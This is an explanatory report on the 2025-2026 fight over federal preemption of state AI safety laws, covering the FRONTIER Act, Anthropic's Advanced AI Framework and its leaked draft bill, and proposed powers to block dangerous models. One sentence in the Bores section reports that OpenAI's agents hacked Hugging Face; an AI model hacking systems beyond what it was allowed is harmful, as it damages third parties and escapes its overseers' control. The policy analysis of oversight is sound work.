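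President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in BEAD, the broadband programme to which Cruz had tied the moratorium. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) reported in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, insisted his state would go on regulating AI.

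Some states made concessions. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A Republican legislator in Utah had proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

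Utah's bill was close to the law Anthropic had endorsed in California, so the administration was objecting to much more than broad laws like Colorado's. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Anthropic also wanted a national standard, but it had not said how demanding one must be to justify overriding state laws.

### The House draft of June 2026

Obernolte and Trahan released the first detailed proposal on June 4. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* explains that states could still have regulated AI once it was released, and that general laws would have stayed in force (Hendrix, 2026).

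Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft contained federal rules, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety plan, hire licensed auditors every six months, and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. California's SB 53 requires no audits, so on paper the draft was stronger. But the audit and disclosure requirements would have expired after three years, along with the block on state laws, unless Congress renewed them.

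The draft would also have overridden state laws that had little to do with catastrophic risk, on subjects the federal safety rules did not cover. Besides the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, Trahan's office listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

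The Business Software Alliance and another technology trade group supported the draft. Its critics included Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures". They had reason to worry, because it is hard to separate developing a model from using it. A state that forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm is regulating their use, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply, and its lawyers could then argue that the state is regulating development.

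### Why Anthropic wanted more than transparency

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on June 10, six days after the House draft. The framework was a much more demanding proposal than the 2025 transparency standard.

In the essay he published with it, Amodei still thought disclosure had been the right place to start, but now wrote that "the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps serious risks from AI systems acting on their own.

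Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, not just ask its manufacturer to publish test results, and Amodei wanted a government body that could similarly block or reverse a model's release. He thought stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he didn't want to write those rules yet.

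Mythos is good evidence for this change of mind. A disclosure law helps people find out that a model is dangerous, but it does nothing about the danger once they know. The model had also alarmed officials who were not fond of Anthropic, so the case did not rest on the company's word alone.

Under the framework, which would apply to the developers described earlier, each company would have to:

- test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse;
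- publish a safety framework, a system card for each major release, and a report on its overall risks every six months;
- give at least one independent evaluator access to its most capable models and its unredacted reports, and let the evaluator publish a review;
- protect its models from theft by outsiders and by its own staff; *and*
- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

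Anthropic was less definite about how the government should stop a dangerous model, and offered a set of options. An agency would read the reports and evaluations to check whether a company had skipped a report, chosen an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little time. It would also check whether the evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the model's safeguards on. In any of these cases, the agency could fine the company, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

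To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to seek these remedies in court. They might let it act immediately in an emergency, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it. Anthropic wrote that policymakers could "begin with a lighter-touch model" and strengthen it later.

### When states would have to yield

Anthropic stated its terms for overriding state law most fully in the framework's preemption clause. It wrote that Congress "should not preempt state law unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime", and defined such a regime as one that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework" for catastrophic risks. In a shorter summary, Anthropic asked for a federal law "at least as strong" as its proposal. Until such a law existed, "states should retain full authority to legislate."

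Even a strong federal law would displace state rules only on the functions that Congress had expressly taken over. Anthropic's examples were testing for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. States would keep their laws on everything else, such as child safety and consumer protection. People could still sue under state statutes and common law, and complying with the federal rules would not be a defence. If the federal law was ambiguous, courts should favour the states.

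Suppose Congress passed such a law and a model then helped someone attack a hospital's computers. The hospital could still sue the developer for negligence in state court, but the federal deadline for reporting the attack to officials would probably replace any state deadline.

This was much more than Anthropic had asked for in 2025, when a federal disclosure law would have been enough. But the clause didn't make clear what a law had to contain to match "the strongest measures", because Anthropic offered several ways to block a model, some much stronger than others. A member of Congress could pick the mildest option and claim to have followed the framework, and a state legislator could answer that only the toughest one met the test.

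### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills and introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Obernolte's office presented it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork.

The bill's preemption was narrower than in June. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill was also tougher on companies. The government would license the auditors, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

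Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, also liked the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Amodei had made a similar objection to the moratorium, though this gap would have lasted months or a few years rather than ten years.

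Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a document from Representative Lori Trahan's office that collects praise for the bill. It includes no AI developers, so Anthropic's absence is weak evidence of what the company thought of the bill.

### The draft bill that leaked in October

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the text. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

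Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the department. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

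Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The department would also have to explain why a milder measure would not work.

The table compares the draft with the June framework. Its description of the draft is based on Hashim and on Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

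| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; government standards, and possibly licences and pooled funding | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the developer may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe only |
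| Size of the catastrophe | In line with SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who could block it | A government agency, directly or through a court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of which developers the law covers; wider rulemaking possible | Almost no power to make rules |
| State laws that would yield | Those on functions Congress had expressly taken over | Those on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
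| State lawsuits | Statutory and common-law claims survive | Liability claims survive, but states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risks |

The figure of 50 deaths drew the most attention. Mother Jones objected that the government could not regulate a model likely to kill only a few people. The new blocking power would not apply to such a model, but the objection overstates the effect because the draft left many other laws in place. Anthropic had already recommended California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the figure was not a retreat from its position in June.

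The June options also included going through a court. The bigger changes were in the grounds for blocking a model and in the checks on evaluators. In June, a company that skipped its evaluation could have lost permission to release further models, but under the draft, skipping it would not have been grounds for blocking any model.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a released model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but that the work would take eight months. Under the framework, an agency could act because the evaluator had found a significant risk. Under the draft, the company's lawyers could argue that a danger eight months away is not imminent, and the judge would not have to give the evaluator's opinion any special weight. The FRONTIER Act also required an imminent risk, but it let the commerce secretary act first.

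In June, Anthropic itself had warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for whichever evaluator will ask the least of them. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. The draft dropped these protections and did not require licences. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

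The lack of rulemaking power in Anthropic's draft is just as hard to reconcile with its request, when it endorsed SB 53, that regulators be able to update the rules. The draft would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With the main state laws also gone, only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stricter.

The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim praised its rules on company security and its treatment of automated AI research. Bullock liked its provisions on evaluators' access to information, and thought Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" when other frontier companies had not.

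### Would the public have been less safe?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the draft would leave people less protected against catastrophic risks than existing law does. Mowshowitz collects Calvin's comments and those of other critics in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Calvin's main evidence was a provision that appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. State courts have a general power to order a defendant to stop doing something harmful. If they lost that power for AI catastrophes and the federal replacement was very hard to use, a dangerous model could be harder to stop than before.

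He was right about the states. This part of the draft is also the hardest to reconcile with the June framework, which would have protected claims under state law. A claim helps someone in danger much less if the court can award money after a disaster but can't order the company to prevent it.

His conclusion is less certain for the federal government. The draft kept the government's powers under other laws, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). Those would include export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June to effectively force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. But the draft also barred other agencies from suspending models, and a company facing suspension would surely have asked a court which provision prevailed.

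Calvin also complained that the judge had to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model running. No judge could have ignored that second harm, because the department would already have had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Still, listing only the harms of blocking a model could lead judges to give them extra weight, and Anthropic could have fixed this with a few words.

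Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, found the draft weaker than some state laws on internal use of models, reporting deadlines and the types of risk it covered. He pointed out that by Anthropic's June test, such a bill should not preempt state law at all. Wiener raised the same issue, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026).

Their argument was stronger. The draft took the milder options from the June list and left out some of the protections, so it did not match the framework's strongest measures. It still overrode most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require.

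Bores also thought the June framework was out of date. Over the summer OpenAI's agents had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and in September Amodei had called for slower development of AI. In October Anthropic was asking Congress for less than it had wanted in June, while warning that the danger had grown.

### Fear of the executive branch

Bullock offered the most sympathetic explanation. The draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, and someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers because they are the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse.

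The Pentagon's blacklist and the unpublished export order gave Anthropic good reason to be afraid. A power to block models is dangerous if officials can use it to punish a company for its opinions.

Critics thought this fear had influenced the company too much. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic seemed to worry more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Hashim described the company as "focused on protecting itself".

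Requiring a judge's approval addresses the fear of abuse fairly well, but that fear doesn't justify other parts of the draft. A judge could check for political favouritism and still give some weight to an independent evaluator's findings. Licensing would give officials some influence over evaluators, but Anthropic had been willing to explore it in June, four months after the blacklisting. Requiring court approval therefore looks like a reasonable response to what had happened to Anthropic, but the loose rules on evaluators look more like a concession to developers in general.

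Sacks, by contrast, said the draft's lower threshold for frontier systems could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. In the June framework, the lower computing threshold applied only to companies that also met its revenue or spending test. If the draft kept those conditions, the threshold would apply to very few startups.

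### Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X on October 18. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints much of his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the draft as the June framework put into legislative language, which Anthropic had shared with a few offices that wanted to see how its ideas would look as a bill. It did not contain everything the company hoped to see in law.

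He conceded most on preemption, admitting that the wording was "not precise enough". Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also gave a political reason for including preemption, which was that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation. That described Congress fairly in 2025 and much of 2026, but it means Anthropic was offering preemption in exchange for votes, and the critics thought it was offering too much.

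On blocking, Cimino defended the use of courts but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the mechanism to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, and the two sides argue about it afterwards. The comparison therefore supports a faster procedure than critics found in Anthropic's draft. Mowshowitz wanted to go further and let the government take a model down before going to court, since some AI disasters might be irreversible.

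Cimino said Anthropic had taken the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries directly from California law, though it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. The figures match, but SB 53 uses them to define which risks a company must assess and disclose, and it never stops a model. A high threshold in a disclosure law reduces what the public learns, whereas in a law that blocks models, it requires the government to leave a model running even if the model is likely to kill 40 people.

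iXBT reports that Cimino also promised proposals on who could act as an evaluator, including measures against choosing the most lenient one. If Anthropic carried out all of this, it would answer many of the objections, particularly those about state powers and evaluators.

No revised text seems to have become public by early December. On November 5, the law firm Baker Botts was still describing the leaked version to its clients in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

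### Has Anthropic's position been constant since 2024?

Cimino wrote that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state law on AI safety only "if it passes a very strong federal standard". Anthropic's documents support part of this claim.

| Document | What the federal law had to do | What would happen to state law |
|---|---|---|
| Post on targeted regulation, October 2024 | Make developers publish safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to check them | It was a "backstop if necessary", and a federal law could override it |
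| Amodei's essay, June 2025 | Make developers publish their tests and safeguards | Narrow disclosure laws would apply until the federal standard replaced them |
| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Match the framework's strongest measures, including outside evaluation and a way to block or deter dangerous models | Only rules on specific functions would yield |
| Leaked draft, October 2026 | Require outside evaluation, and let a court block models in an emergency | Rules on three subjects would yield, and states could not suspend models |

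In all four, Anthropic wanted a federal law in place before states lost their own. It also never asked Congress to override every kind of state AI law. Cimino was right on these two points, which mattered most in the fight over the moratorium.

The words "very strong" do not match Anthropic's earlier positions. The 2024 post said that a federal law could preempt state law but did not make this depend on the law's strength. In 2025 Anthropic would have accepted a weaker law that required disclosure, with no outside testing and no power to stop a release. When it endorsed SB 53 that September, it said it preferred federal action to "a patchwork of state regulations" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*), but did not say how strong the federal law should be.

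In June 2026, Anthropic began demanding a very strong law in exchange for overriding state laws. The stricter terms were reasonable, because models had become more dangerous and states had passed laws worth keeping. But four months later, Anthropic circulated a draft that did not meet its new standard.

### A federal floor

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption". The act would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective ones in place, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

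If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them 72 hours, the state's deadline would still apply. The original bill would probably have blocked a new deadline like that. Other comparisons will be harder. A state might require a more detailed report but allow more time to write it, and somebody would have to decide whether that protects the public better.

A federal minimum standard does little for companies that want one set of rules, since any state can still set stricter ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, estimates that full preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence that differing state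 laws are very costly.

By December 4, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One was Trahan's. The others were the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws.

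These bills meet Anthropic's conditions on state law more easily than its own October draft did. The June framework limited how far Congress should go in overriding the states but did not require it to override them. A law that leaves stronger state rules alone is therefore compatible with everything Anthropic asked for in June. It fits less well with what Cimino wrote in October, that common federal standards made sense for disclosing tests and reporting incidents, because companies could still face different state rules on both under a federal floor.

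The bills only partly match Anthropic's other terms. MONITOR would require government approval before each release of an advanced model, which resembles the aviation system Amodei held up as an example. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic had written in June that a government agency would "ideally" be able to do the evaluators' job. But SAFE would also let the commerce secretary block a release, while Anthropic's October draft reserved that decision for a judge.

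SAFE would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve, which goes beyond anything in Anthropic's draft. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, but Cimino said a month later that Anthropic was still working out whether such ideas could become law. Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time given how quickly Amodei says AI is changing.

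None of the three is close to passing. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so an ordinary bill will still need at least four Republican votes, and Trump would have to sign it. The administration has begun to impose some oversight itself. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. In June, Anthropic wanted independent evaluation, among other things, from Congress before states gave up any of their laws. The White House is now asking for a version of it without a federal statute or preemption.
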